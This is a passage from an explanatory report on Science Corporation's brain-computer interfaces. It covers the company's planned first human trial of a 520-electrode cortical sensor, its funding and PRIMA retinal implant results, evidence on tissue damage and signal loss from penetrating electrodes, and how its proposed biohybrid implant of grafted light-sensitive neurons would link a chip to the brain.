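# Science Corporation's biohybrid brain interface and its planned first human sensor trial

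## What is Science Corporation preparing to test?

Science Corporation, of Alameda, California, develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the nervous system, send signals into it, or both. Max Hodak, a former president of the brain-implant company Neuralink, founded it in 2021 with Alan Mardinly. Its most ambitious project is an implant that would connect to the brain through living neurons held in a chip. In April 2026 the company was preparing the first human test of a much simpler device.

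Science Corporation wants to lay a pea-sized device with 520 recording electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain, according to The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor*. The patient would already need major brain surgery, perhaps because of a stroke, so the surgeon would have the skull open anyway. Murat Günel, who chairs the neurosurgery department at Yale School of Medicine, leads the programme.

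The first device, a 520-electrode sensor, contains no living neurons, so the trial will test only part of what Science wants to build. The sensor only records. The later device, the biohybrid implant, would hold genetically altered neurons between tiny lamps and electrodes, and these neurons would grow connections into the brain. Science treats the two devices as steps in one programme, and the same surgeon is responsible for both. A successful sensor trial would show that Science's hardware can rest on a human brain without doing harm and pick up usable signals there, but not whether transplanted neurons can survive in a person or connect with the brain's own cells.

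The trial would test only part of how the biohybrid implant is meant to record brain activity. Science Corporation's *Biohybrid* describes an implant whose electrodes record neurons inside the device, which fire when signals reach them from the brain. The sensor has no such neurons, so its electrodes have to record the patient's own brain cells from above. It also has 520 electrodes, whereas the company describes hundreds of thousands of electrodes and light sources in the biohybrid implant. A clean result would show that a human brain tolerates the hardware and that surgeons can place it, which is worth knowing before anyone adds cells, but it would provide much less evidence about how well the finished implant could read the brain.

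### Neurons, electrodes and channels

A neuron is a cell that signals by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. The sensor would lie on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, where much of the activity behind movement, sensation and speech takes place.

An electrode is a piece of conducting material that can record from neurons or stimulate them. When it records, it picks up the small voltages that nearby neurons produce, and a computer tries to interpret them. A BCI that lets a paralysed person move a cursor works this way. When an electrode stimulates, it delivers current that makes neurons fire, which can produce a sensation. Some devices do both, but the sensor would only record, so it could not restore a lost sense or treat the stroke that brought the patient to surgery.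 In the first cases, Günel aims only to check that the device is safe and that it records brain activity.

Engineers usually give the size of a BCI as its number of channels, or separate signal lines. Science Corporation defines the channel count as the number of neurons or brain regions that a device can record or stimulate at the same time, and treats it as an upper limit on the flow of information between brain and machine. "Upper limit" is accurate because devices with the same channel count can differ in what each channel records. An electrode beside a single neuron may pick up that neuron's individual spikes, while an electrode on the brain's surface mostly picks up a field potential, the summed voltage of many neurons, which is slower and less specific.

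BCI companies differ largely in how they bring electrodes near the neurons. Neuralink inserts fine threads into the cortex, while Synchron passes its device through the blood vessels to avoid opening the skull. Science's sensor is a surface array, which lies on the cortex without piercing it, but surgeons still have to open the skull to place it. Science, whose one product for patients is an eye implant, is moving into the human brain later than these rivals. By April 2026, according to The Next Web, Neuralink had implanted its device in more than 20 people, while Science had yet to place anything on a human cortex.

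### The people

Hodak studied biomedical engineering at Duke University and ran Transcriptic, a robotic laboratory that life scientists could use remotely, according to XPRIZE's *Max Hodak*. He then co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and was its president for four years. He is chief executive of Science Corporation.

The idea of connecting through neurons appears to go back to the founders' time at Neuralink. On 17 November 2026 the US patent office granted Neuralink a patent on a "cell-based brain-machine interface", and Hodak and Mardinly are among its twelve inventors. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) traces the first application to September 2021, the year the two founded Science. The patent describes neurons grown outside the body and laid on the cortex, where they send fibres down into the brain. Neuralink owns the patent, and neither company has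 disclosed whether Science has a licence. Every independent claim requires living cells that grow into the brain, so on that description the patent would not cover the sensor, but it could matter a good deal for the biohybrid implant.

Hodak (2026) announced Günel's appointment on 31 March 2026 in *Science Appoints Murat Günel, MD, as Medical Director for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, after the two had been talking for two years. Günel studies the development of the cortex and the genetics of brain disorders. He keeps all of his academic and clinical posts, including department chair at Yale and neurosurgeon-in-chief of the Yale New Haven Health System. At Science, he will develop the clinical and surgical programmes for the biohybrid project. Hodak said the company needed a surgeon at this stage because it has to design an operation "as sophisticated as the device itself." The announcement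 did not mention the sensor plan, which became public two weeks later.

### The money

Science raised $230 million in March 2026. The company's *Science Closes $230 Million Series C to Fund Commercialization of PRIMA* lists the venture investors Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed and Y Combinator among the backers, along with IQT, which invests on behalf of the US intelligence community, and puts total funding since 2021 at about $490 million. Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) cites an unnamed person for the $1.5 billion valuation, which includes the new money. That valuation made Science the second most valuable brain-implant company, after Neuralink. The company had about 150 employees that spring.

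Eight months later, Science raised another $400 million. *Max Hodak's Science raises $400m* (Dina, 2026) gives a valuation of $3.5 billion, again from one unnamed person, this time speaking to the news site TechCrunch. *Science Corp raises $400m to expand its PRIMA vision implant in Europe* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company itself disclosed no valuation and named no lead investor. Total funding now exceeds $900 million.

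If both figures are right, the company's value more than doubled between March and November. In both rounds, the company listed its retinal implant, PRIMA, first among the uses of the money and the biohybrid project further down. The main event between the rounds was PRIMA's approval for sale in Europe, and Science reported no human results from the biohybrid programme in that time that could have affected the valuation. The increase is therefore weak evidence of what investors think about using living neurons. The money does give the company longer to work on the biohybrid implant before that project has to earn anything.

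### PRIMA, the implant that Science already sells

PRIMA is for people with geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration in which the light-sensing cells at the centre of the retina die. A surgeon slides a silicon chip, 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, under the dead patch. The patient wears glasses with a camera and a projector that casts the camera's image onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns that light into a pulse of current that stimulates the surviving retinal cells, which pass the signal towards the brain. The chip needs no battery or cable. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested it at 17 sites in five European countries. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial as *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore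 Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025).

Surgeons implanted the PRIMA chip in 38 people, but the investigators measured only 32 of them at 12 months, because three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Of the 32, 26 gained at least ten letters on an eye chart, the threshold the investigators had set for a meaningful improvement. The mean gain was 25.5 letters when participants could choose between the PRIMA glasses and their natural sight, and 24.5 with the glasses on. Press accounts often report the 25.5 figure as the average for all 38 patients. Without the glasses, participants' sight had not changed from before surgery, which is good evidence that the gain comes from the device. Some of the gain comes from magnification, though. When Holz and colleagues tested the chip without zoom, average acuity was about 20/417, and participants read smaller letters by enlarging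 the image up to twelve times. The trial had no control group, and a questionnaire about daily life showed no change, although the trial was too small to detect one reliably.

Nineteen people, half of those who received the implant, had a total of 26 serious adverse events, including raised pressure in the eye, holes in the retina and one retinal detachment. The investigators attributed every event to the surgery, either alone or together with the device. Most happened within two months of the operation, and nearly all of those cleared up within another two months. Four of the 26 were severe, and none was life-threatening.

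The three-year results, released in October 2026 in a company announcement and a conference talk, are harder to interpret. *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (2026) reports a mean gain of 29 letters, with 14 people gaining 15 or more, but these figures come from only 18 of the original 38 participants. The company could assess 27 people for safety, and it reported three further serious adverse events after the first year. Hodak said that PRIMA "is working better at month 36 than it did at month six." At six months, however, the investigators had measured 35 people, whose mean gain was about 16 letters when they wore the glasses. If those who gained little were also those who stopped coming, the average would rise without anyone's sight improving. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) raised this problem and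 asked whether the comparisons over time used the same individuals. It also pointed out that a missing measurement does not mean the device failed. Counting all 20 missing people as failures would give a success rate of 37% (14 of 38), which is surely too low. The true figure for the whole group is higher, but it can't be determined from the published data.

PRIMA received European approval in July 2026, when DEKRA, a certification body, issued the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. Inside BCI's *Science Corporation names Darius Shahida President* (2026) reports that the approval covers 30 countries and that the device is also launching in the United Kingdom. The company expected the first commercial implants to take place in Germany soon after the approval, according to Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* (2026).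 The United States application was still pending in the autumn. Science is using the Humanitarian Device Exemption, a route for devices that treat small groups of patients. Geographic atrophy affects about five million people worldwide, but according to Dina, the company persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that advanced disease in both eyes is uncommon enough to qualify.

PRIMA matters to the brain project mainly as evidence of what the company can do. Science designed the trial with its advisory board and analysed the data, while hospital doctors carried it out. The company then took the device through European review and into production, which many young implant companies never manage. However, Science did not invent PRIMA, which Daniel Palanker developed at Stanford University. The implants in the first small human trial came from Pixium Vision, a Paris company.

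PRIMA provides very little evidence about the sensor or the biohybrid implant. It sits in the eye and stimulates retinal cells, whereas the sensor would sit on the cortex and record brain activity. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* classes PRIMA as "simple stimulation", with settings fixed in advance and no neural signal to adjust them. Three years of PRIMA data therefore cannot show that Science can record brain activity. PRIMA also contains no cells, so its safety record has no bearing on how lab-grown neurons would behave on a person's cortex.

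### Two timetables

The earliest start date anyone has given for the sensor trial is 2027, which Günel called "optimistic" in April 2026. He was then in discussions with institutional review boards, the hospital and university committees that must approve research on people. Science did not plan to seek FDA approval for this first trial, arguing that such a small device adds no significant risk to an operation the patient already needs.

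The target date for the biohybrid implant is earlier than one would expect. According to Inside BCI, Hodak told Bloomberg in November 2026 that the company hoped to test the living-neuron device in a person within 16 months, which means by about March 2028. He said the company had chosen a first disease but did not name it.

The two dates are close together. If the first patient received a sensor in January 2027, Science would have about fourteen months to learn from it before the biohybrid deadline. If the sensor trial began at the end of 2027, which would still meet Günel's "optimistic" date, the company would have only about three months to collect recordings from several patients, check for late complications and change a design. Science may plan to run the two efforts in parallel, using the sensor more to rehearse the surgery than to gather data for the design. One of the dates may also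 slip; Hodak expressed his as a hope, and The Next Web had described the biohybrid idea in April as "years from validation." The company has not publicly explained how the schedules fit together.

Coverage from November 2026 suggests that the first placement has not happened. On 17 November, Dina, citing TechCrunch, described Science as still designing the first human trials of its biohybrid programme with Günel. The wording leaves it unclear whether those trials include the sensor or only the device with living neurons. Neither Dina nor Inside BCI, which published a day later, mentioned a patient who had received either one.

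## Do electrodes pushed into the brain cause damage and wear out?

Science's case for using living neurons starts with a problem with ordinary electrodes, which must sit very close to a neuron to record its spikes. In Science Corporation's *Biohybrid neural interfaces* (2024), Hodak argues that placing anything in the brain destroys some tissue, so using electrodes to record more neurons also kills more of them. He adds that electrodes typically degrade over time. Both points are correct, but they are fairly weak objections to today's implants. Dozens of people have lived with penetrating electrodes, which surgeons push into brain tissue, and most of the implants that researchers have followed closely kept working for years. The argument is much stronger against future devices with hundreds of thousands of channels.

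Most of the human evidence comes from the Utah array, a silicon chip about 4 millimetres square with up to 100 needles. Each needle is 1 to 1.5 millimetres long and records at its tip. A surgeon lays the chip on the cortex and drives the needles in with an air-powered tool.

### From torn vessels to weaker signals

The cortex is so dense with small blood vessels that a needle cannot avoid cutting some. *Investigating the Association between Motor Function, Neuroinflammation, and Recording Metrics* describes the usual result. The damage opens the blood–brain barrier, the lining that keeps most of the blood's contents out of brain tissue. The brain's own immune cells become active, and others arrive from the blood. They release inflammatory molecules and reactive forms of oxygen, which kill neurons and corrode the electrode's surface. Support cells called astrocytes help form a scar around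 the electrode. Because the immune cells cannot clear the electrode away, the reaction never fully ends.

The scar weakens the recording because a spike's voltage drops steeply with distance. An electrode can usually pick out single neurons only within about 100 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair. *Spatial transcriptomics at the brain-electrode interface in rat motor cortex* reports that six weeks after insertion, rats had clear scarring across that distance, along with a steady fall in signal amplitude. Neurons in the same zone also seemed sparser, but the sample was too small to confirm this. In people, *Insertional effect following electrode implantation* puts the scar around deep-brain electrodes at 25 to more than 150 micrometres thick, though these electrodes are much larger than the needles of a Utah array. The thickest of these scars could put every neuron out of range.

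Researchers disagree more about how many neurons die. *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue* reports that the cortex under Utah arrays in monkeys had thinned to about 70% of its normal depth after six months, usually because some neurons had died in every layer. Those arrays also delivered current, but the loss was never concentrated near the needle tips, where the current leaves, which suggests that the array itself did most of the harm. By contrast, *Comprehensive Analysis of Tissue Preservation and Recording Quality from Chronic Multielectrode Implants* (Freire and colleagues, 2011) reports very little cell loss in animals up to six months after implantation, although astrocytes had reacted along the electrode tracks. The review of deep-brain electrodes found that neuron loss was less prominent in people than in animals, but its human samples came from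 patients with brain disease, often after years of stimulation, so they are hard to compare with healthy animals.

Softer materials may not solve the problem. *Friend, Not Foe* describes thin, flexible polymer probes that caused more neuron loss in the lower cortex after 12 months than after six, but complete tissue loss in the upper cortex was less common in the 12-month group.

### One man's brain after seven months

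Szymanski, Kellis and colleagues (2021) examined the brain tissue under two of the three Utah arrays implanted in a 64-year-old man with a spinal injury, who died of unrelated causes seven months after receiving them. This let them compare the tissue directly with the recordings (*Neuropathological effects of chronically implanted, intracortical microelectrodes in a tetraplegic patient*).

One array, in the area that handles touch, had worked badly from the start. Only two of its 96 channels recorded clear spikes in at least a fifth of the sessions, and stimulation through it never produced a sensation. Under this array, the researchers found dead cortex near the needle tips and more dead tissue in the white matter below. On the second array, further back in the brain, 32 channels met the same standard. This array had also caused inflammation, scarring and some neuron loss, with small bleeds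 under the corner that recorded worst, but the number of its channels with detectable spikes rose over the seven months.

The surgeon had needed three strokes of the insertion tool to seat the touch array and two for the other. Szymanski and colleagues think the repeated attempts caused much of the damage, and the team has since changed its technique to hold the array steady. This single case suggests that the harm from a penetrating electrode depends a good deal on how it is inserted, so better surgery could reduce it. The second array also shows that injured tissue can still yield usable recordings.

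### Two decades of Utah arrays in people

The largest body of human data comes from BrainGate, a US trial that began in 2004 and has given Utah arrays to people with paralysis. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 participants over a combined 12,203 days. The researchers counted 68 adverse events related to the device. Six were serious, and about half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the metal connector that passes through the scalp. No participant needed the device removed for safety reasons or had an infection inside the skull, and the researchers attributed no death or permanent increase in disability to the implant.

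However, two participants, both with earlier head injuries, had seizures four days after surgery, and one of them had bled slightly around an array during the operation. When surgeons removed another participant's array at the end of her time in the trial, a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres across came away with it, including some of the surface of the cortex. She went back to her usual activities the next day.

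That safety record is good, but it would probably have missed a slight loss of hand control. Of the 20 arrays, 19 sat in the part of the cortex that controls the hand, but all 14 people already had severe weakness in their arms and legs, so a little extra clumsiness would have been very hard to detect. *Microelectrode implantation in motor cortex causes fine motor deficit* looked for this kind of harm in animals that could move normally. Those with implants walked more slowly and slipped more often on a task that needed precise steps, though their general movement looked normal. Such a deficit would matter little to a person who cannot use their hands, but a great deal to a healthy person considering an implant.

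Signals from the same 14 people lasted better than many researchers had expected. In *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,319 recording sessions over periods of up to 7.6 years. They counted an electrode as detecting spikes if it registered at least two a second. On average, 41% of electrodes did so in the first three months of recording and 34% in the last three. So about a sixth of the working electrodes stopped detecting spikes, but more than half of all electrodes had not detected them at the start. Spikes also became smaller, possibly because the electrodes' insulation was breaking down, but background noise shrank at a similar rate, so the spikes stayed about as easy to detect.

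Some arrays did worse than the average. Three declined sharply within the first year, one of them after the participant's connector struck a headboard. A fourth recorded poorly throughout, probably because tension on its wires kept the needles from sitting properly in the cortex. The failures linked to the headboard and the wires were at least partly mechanical, and a better connector or cable might prevent them.

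*Histological Confirmation of Myelinated Neural Filaments*, which makes the case for a rival electrode, cites a much worse figure for this type of array: an 85% loss of signal over three years. Individual arrays may well have done that badly, but Hahn and colleagues averaged results from 20 arrays, so theirs is the better estimate of what a typical patient can expect. Neither figure shows whether an array could work for the rest of someone's life. A person paralysed at 20 might need it for 50 years, and the BrainGate arrays had been in place for less than three years on average.

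### Losing spikes without losing control

The number of electrodes that detect spikes is only a rough guide to how useful an implant is. Hahn and colleagues also measured how well each array's signals indicated the direction a participant wanted to move a cursor. They split a decoder's output into a part that pointed at the target and a part that was noise, then divided the first by the second. A score above 1 meant the array carried useful information about the intended movement. Able-bodied people using an ordinary mouse scored 6.29, and a typical array scored about a third of that.

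Eleven of the 14 arrays with suitable data kept a score above 1 throughout. The average score rose slightly, by 0.34, although fewer electrodes were detecting spikes across the trial as a whole. This is partly because the decoder used the total power of the fast electrical activity at each electrode, which includes spikes from neurons too faint or too far away to pick out individually. One participant's array detected few clear spikes, but its signals still carried a lot of information about movement.

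Neuralink's first patient is the best-known example of this difference. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh received an implant with 1,024 electrodes spread over 64 flexible threads. In the following weeks, many of the threads slipped out of his cortex, and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink disclosed the problem that May without saying how many threads had moved; the *Wall Street Journal* put it at about 85%. The company changed its software to rely more on the combined activity of groups of neurons, and by its account Arbaugh's performance soon passed his earlier best.

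This failure happened because the threads moved and had little to do with scarring, so the remedy was partly surgical. For the second patient, in the summer of 2024, Neuralink limited the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. It reported no retraction within the first weeks. The company's occasional updates on its later patients are much weaker evidence than BrainGate's session-by-session data.

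Software can only work with whatever signal is left. In *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024) followed a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. She used an implant at home for seven years, until the signals became too weak for reliable control. The researchers found no technical fault. Her electrodes lay on the surface of the brain, so electrodes that don't pierce the cortex can also lose their signal.

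### Speech from 256 electrodes

The strongest evidence that penetrating electrodes don't soon wear out comes from a man with ALS. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his use of a speech implant at home, and *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) names him as Casey Harrell. In 2023, surgeons placed four 64-electrode Utah arrays in the part of his cortex that controls speech. As he tries to speak, a decoder estimates which sounds he intends, and language software turns them into words on a screen.

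Over nearly two years, Harrell kept a full-time job and used the system for more than 3,800 hours, producing about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes, by Hahn and colleagues' threshold of two spikes a second. That is far above the BrainGate average of 36%, although Harrell's arrays are newer, sit in a different brain area and were assessed while he was trying to speak.

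The headline accuracy of over 99% comes from tests in which Harrell read sentences from a screen and tried to voice them, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as entirely correct at first, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct. The decoder also retrained itself in the background as his brain signals drifted, so the stable performance reflects both the electrodes and the software. These results come from one person, connected to a cart of computers by wires running through his scalp.

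Pat Bennett, who also has ALS, received the same number of electrodes as Harrell at Stanford in March 2022. According to *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person's intended words to computer screen* (Goldman, 2023), her implant reached 62 words a minute after four months of training. It got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 9.1% wrong with a vocabulary of 50. Harrell's system, with a similarly large vocabulary and no more electrodes, got fewer than 1% wrong in its best tests. This isn't a clean comparison, because the two people, the exact placement of their arrays and the amount of training data all differed.

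*Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that implants turned the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS directly into intelligible speech, and that a 58-year-old trained singer whom the disease had gradually silenced was able to sing a scale. These results show what a decoder can extract from the signals but add little evidence about how long the electrodes last.

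### What would change with a million neurons

Hodak accepts much of this but objects to how the damage scales. He writes that destroying 10,000 cells to record 1,000 might be "perfectly justified" for someone with a serious injury, but that "it really hurts as a scaling characteristic." At that ratio, recording a million neurons would destroy ten million.

Ten million neurons would be about one in 1,600 of the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex, by a widely used count from 2009. It is more important to compare the loss with the number of neurons near the implant, because a device with a million channels would concentrate its electrodes in the area that does the job the patient needs, such as moving a hand or producing speech. Healthy neurons elsewhere can't easily take over that work.

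The cortex has a surface of roughly 2,000 square centimetres, with about 80,000 neurons under each square millimetre. A Utah array covers 16 square millimetres, or about 1.3 million neurons. Losing 10,000 of them would be a loss of less than 1%. Losing ten million would be equivalent to killing every neuron under a patch of cortex 11 millimetres on each side. The entire hand area of the motor cortex is only a few times larger than that, so the implant would destroy a large share of the neurons it was there to record.

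These calculations depend on the ten-to-one ratio, which Hodak offers as an illustration, not a measurement. The true ratio may be worse for some devices. Science Corporation says each probe destroys thousands of neurons, though it also says that inserting dozens of probes is unlikely to cause noticeable harm. A probe that kills 5,000 neurons would have to record from 500 to reach ten to one, and a Utah needle has only one recording site.

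The number of neurons killed for each one recorded could also fall. A needle 1.5 millimetres long that killed every neuron within 100 micrometres of its centre would destroy about 1,400 at average density. If the dead zone were half as wide, it would destroy about 350, because the volume shrinks with the square of the radius. Thinner probes with many recording sites along their length would therefore do much less damage for each neuron recorded. Hodak notes that electrodes work poorly below a certain size, which limits how far this can go. Even if one neuron died for each one recorded, a device recording a million neurons would kill nearly as many as lie beneath a whole Utah array.

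Patients may not need a million neurons. When Hahn and colleagues tested random subsets of electrodes, cursor control improved by about the same amount each time the number of electrodes doubled, a roughly logarithmic relationship. If damage rises in proportion to the number of electrodes, each equal gain in control would damage more tissue than the last. But good cursor control may not require enormous numbers of electrodes. If the trend continued to 1,024 electrodes, the best arrays would reach at least 70% of the score of an ordinary mouse. That projection goes well beyond the data, which came from no more than 192 electrodes in any one person. Weak arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to reach the same score, so finding out why they are weak may help those patients more than adding electrodes.

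Larger penetrating implants have been tested in animals. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* describes a 1,024-channel implant for restoring sight. The lifespan of such arrays varies widely between animals, and it is unknown whether an implant that size would suit a person.

Tissue damage is a poor reason to give up on penetrating electrodes at the scale of today's implants, which have a few hundred to a thousand channels. The measured harm has been small, and a person who cannot speak or move has a lot to gain. Damage is a much stronger objection at the scale Science has in mind, which Hodak compares to the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Reaching millions of neurons with anything like current probes would probably do unacceptable damage to the surrounding tissue. That would be a good reason to look for another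 method, but whether living neurons can provide one needs separate evidence.

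## How would living neurons link a chip to the brain?

Science's alternative is to build neurons into the device. The company would place the cells beside the electronics before the operation, and only their axons and dendrites, the fibres that send and receive signals, would enter the brain. The cortex already consists largely of such fibres, tightly packed, and Science expects new ones to grow among them without the destruction that a probe causes.

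### From stem cell to synapse

Science would start with stem cells, which can multiply and turn into other types of cell. It would turn them into neurons and give them the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein. The inside of a resting neuron is at a lower voltage than the fluid around it. When blue light strikes a suitable opsin in the cell's outer membrane, positive ions flow in, the voltage rises and the neuron fires a spike. Neuroscientists call this way of controlling cells optogenetics. Other opsins respond to yellow or red light and silence the neuron instead, as Hong, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating living biomaterials into neuroelectronic systems*.

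The neurons then go into the chip, where Science Corporation's design places each one between a microscopic lamp (a microLED) and an electrode. The most detailed published dimensions come from a simpler version for mice. *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, by Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, describes a sheet of wells, each 10 micrometres across and 15 deep, with room for one neuron. About 118,000 wells fit in a square 5 millimetres wide. The researchers filled them by spinning the sheet in a centrifuge with a suspension of neurons.

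To implant the chip, a surgeon would remove a piece of skull, open the dura (the tough membrane under the bone) and lay the chip on the cortex with the cells facing down. To form synapses, the cells' fibres would then have to get through the pia mater, a thinner membrane that still covers the brain and normally keeps other cells out.

The cell bodies are supposed to stay in the wells, where the lamps and electrodes are, and in mice most seem to have done so. Brown and colleagues found neurons still in the wells months later, but they also saw a few labelled cell bodies in the upper cortex and could not tell whether these had come from the implant.

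### A signal in each direction

To send a signal into the brain, the computer would switch on the lamp beside a grafted neuron, one that came with the implant. The neuron would fire, and the spike would travel down its axon to the synapses it had formed in the cortex. Those synapses would release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the brain's own neuron on the other side. A cortical neuron usually fires only after many inputs arrive within a few milliseconds, so a single synapse is rarely enough. The computer would therefore have to light many grafted neurons connected to the same cell, or it could only slightly change activity that was already under way.

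Reading from the brain would need synapses in the opposite direction, from the axons of brain neurons onto grafted neurons. If enough signals from brain neurons reached a grafted neuron together, it would fire, and the electrode beside it would record the spike. A graft that received few of these synapses could not read from the brain, even if it had sent many axons into the brain and could write to it.

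The electrode would record the brain's neurons only indirectly, through the grafted neuron. A recorded spike could mean that some combination of hundreds of brain cells had just been active, or that the grafted neuron had fired spontaneously, as neurons often do. Hong and colleagues list separating the graft's own activity from the brain's among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Depth could also make it harder to read signals from the brain than to write them to it. In the mice, most of the grafted fibres stayed in the upper cortex, and only sparse axons went deeper. Many deep neurons send dendrites up towards the surface, so a shallow axon can still reach them. But in people, the cells that carry movement commands out of the cortex lie more than a millimetre down, and their main axons run downwards, away from the chip. A graft with shallow fibres might pick up much less of their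 output.

Published experiments cover only part of this chain. Brown and colleagues used neurons from mouse embryos, not stem cells. They lit the graft with a single external lamp through an optical fibre, so they could not switch on neurons individually. They describe a future version with lamps aligned with the wells. Some mice learned to report when the light was on, which shows that information passed from the graft to the brain. It probably travelled through synapses, but the researchers could not rule out another route.

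Their chip had no electrodes, so it could not test electrical reading. The mice in Neuralink's patent controlled a tone with the activity of their grafted neurons, but Inside BCI reports that researchers read that activity with a microscope. As far as is publicly known, individual lamps, individual electrodes and two-way communication through the same graft are therefore still design goals. Science Corporation said when it released the mouse results in 2024 that they were only a small part of its work, so it may have tested more than it has published.

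### Stronger signals and a choice of chemicals

The case for stronger signals is good in principle. Hong and colleagues point out that the quality of an ordinary recording depends partly on chance, because nobody can control where an electrode ends up relative to the nearest cell bodies. In the biohybrid implant, the neuron would sit within about 10 micrometres of its electrode from the start, instead of up to 100, so its spikes should be much larger. Science Corporation calls the signal-to-noise ratio "great" and says this would allow smaller amplifiers that use less power. Low power is important in a device with hundreds of thousands of channels because brain tissue tolerates little warming. However, the company gives no measurements to support the claim.

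Some indirect evidence comes from a device for injured nerves in the arm. Amy Rochford, who now works at Science, and her colleagues grew human muscle cells on a thin film with 32 electrodes and implanted it in rats. Hong and colleagues report that the mean signal-to-noise ratio was about 12 decibels in the first two weeks, then rose to 20 in the third and 32 in the fourth, when the rats' nerves had started to connect with the muscle cells. Over the same period, the share of working electrodes fell from 97% to 25%. The living layer seems to have improved the signal, but it did not stop the electrodes from failing. Science's biohybrid implant would also have electrodes in warm, salty fluid for years, so it would still have some of the wear that affects today's implants.

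Implanted cells can also worsen the brain's response to a probe if they die. Hong and colleagues describe a penetrating probe with neural stem cells in a small well in its shaft and in a gel around it. After a week, this probe had more neurons and fewer scar-forming cells near it than a probe without stem cells. By six weeks the result had reversed, probably because the grafted cells were dying and the gel was breaking down.

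The other claimed gain is control over which neurotransmitter is delivered. Current from an electrode affects any nearby cells and fibres, whereas a grafted neuron releases its own neurotransmitter at its own synapses. Science Corporation suggests using neurons that release dopamine, acetylcholine or glutamate, so that the computer could select among them. A study of Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses dopamine-producing cells, offers some support. In 2015, by the company's account, Blake Byers at Stanford turned a patient's skin cells into neurons and grafted them into a rat, and exciting the graft activated distant parts of the rat's brain.

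To predict a graft's effect, a designer would have to know which cells it connected to as well as which chemical it released. Glutamate excites the cell that receives it, but if that cell inhibits others, the overall effect is less activity in the circuit. Hong and colleagues describe a graft of excitatory neurons that connected mainly with inhibitory cells and strongly suppressed the surrounding activity.

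### A billion synapses, but a million channels

Science Corporation says that a million grafted neurons could form more than a billion synapses with the brain, which it calls "very far from thinking about things in terms of 'channels'". That works out to about 1,000 synapses per neuron, a reasonable figure for a healthy cortical neuron, which often has several thousand. However, nobody has counted the synapses that a neuron forms from a chip on the brain's surface.

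The number of synapses is a poor measure of how much the computer could tell the brain, because all the synapses of one neuron carry the same spikes. Suppose there are N grafted neurons with K synapses each. At any moment, the computer can choose whether each neuron fires, which gives it N choices. The input that reaches the brain is roughly

h = W s

where s is the list of N choices and W is a table with the strength of every synapse. With N at one million and K at 1,000, W has a billion entries. But W depends on how the fibres happened to grow, and the computer controls only s. It has a million switches, each wired to about 1,000 places, and it cannot change the signal at one of those places without changing it at the others. Real synapses differ in strength and sometimes fail to release anything, so the copies are imperfect, but the computer cannot control those differences either.

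Boufidis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired electronics*, call it "biological multiplexing" when one axon connects with hundreds of brain neurons. In engineering, multiplexing usually means sending several separate signals down one line. A branching axon sends one signal to many receivers, which is closer to broadcasting. This could still be valuable because each channel would influence more of the brain and the computer might need fewer channels to produce an effect, although each channel would be less specific.

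Reading has the same limit. A grafted neuron might receive 1,000 inputs, but it adds them up and produces a single train of spikes, from which the electrode cannot recover the separate inputs. This may matter less than it seems, because neurons in the motor cortex tend to vary together during a movement, so the combined signal from many cells can still show what the person intends. The BrainGate decoders already use signals too faint to be traced to individual neurons.

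The bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, which Hodak uses as a yardstick for bandwidth, has around 200 million axons in people. A million grafted neurons would provide 0.5% as many separate lines, and ten million would provide 5%. The comparison is much more favourable if one counts synapses, so it matters which number a claim uses.

The design would be a huge advance in channel density alone. The mouse version has about 4,700 wells per square millimetre, while a Utah array has about six electrodes in the same area. That is still only about one well for every 17 neurons in the cortex below. At that spacing, a million wells would cover about 2 square centimetres, or a square 15 millimetres on each side. The company describes the volume of a million neurons as "far less than a cubic millimeter", but a million cell bodies 10 micrometres across would take up half a cubic millimetre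 on their own, and the wells about three. These volumes are all small, and area is the bigger constraint, because the surgeon has to open at least that much skull. The human cortex is also deeply folded, so a flat chip would miss the large part that lies inside the grooves.

These figures are upper limits, because a channel is lost if its neuron dies or fails to connect, or if its lamp or electrode is faulty. In the mice, about half the wells held visible neurons after three weeks.

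### Working out what each connection means

The neurons in Science's implant would join whatever circuits their fibres encountered, so nobody would know in advance what a given channel would do. The surgeon could choose the general area, such as the part of the cortex that controls the hand, but not the individual connections.

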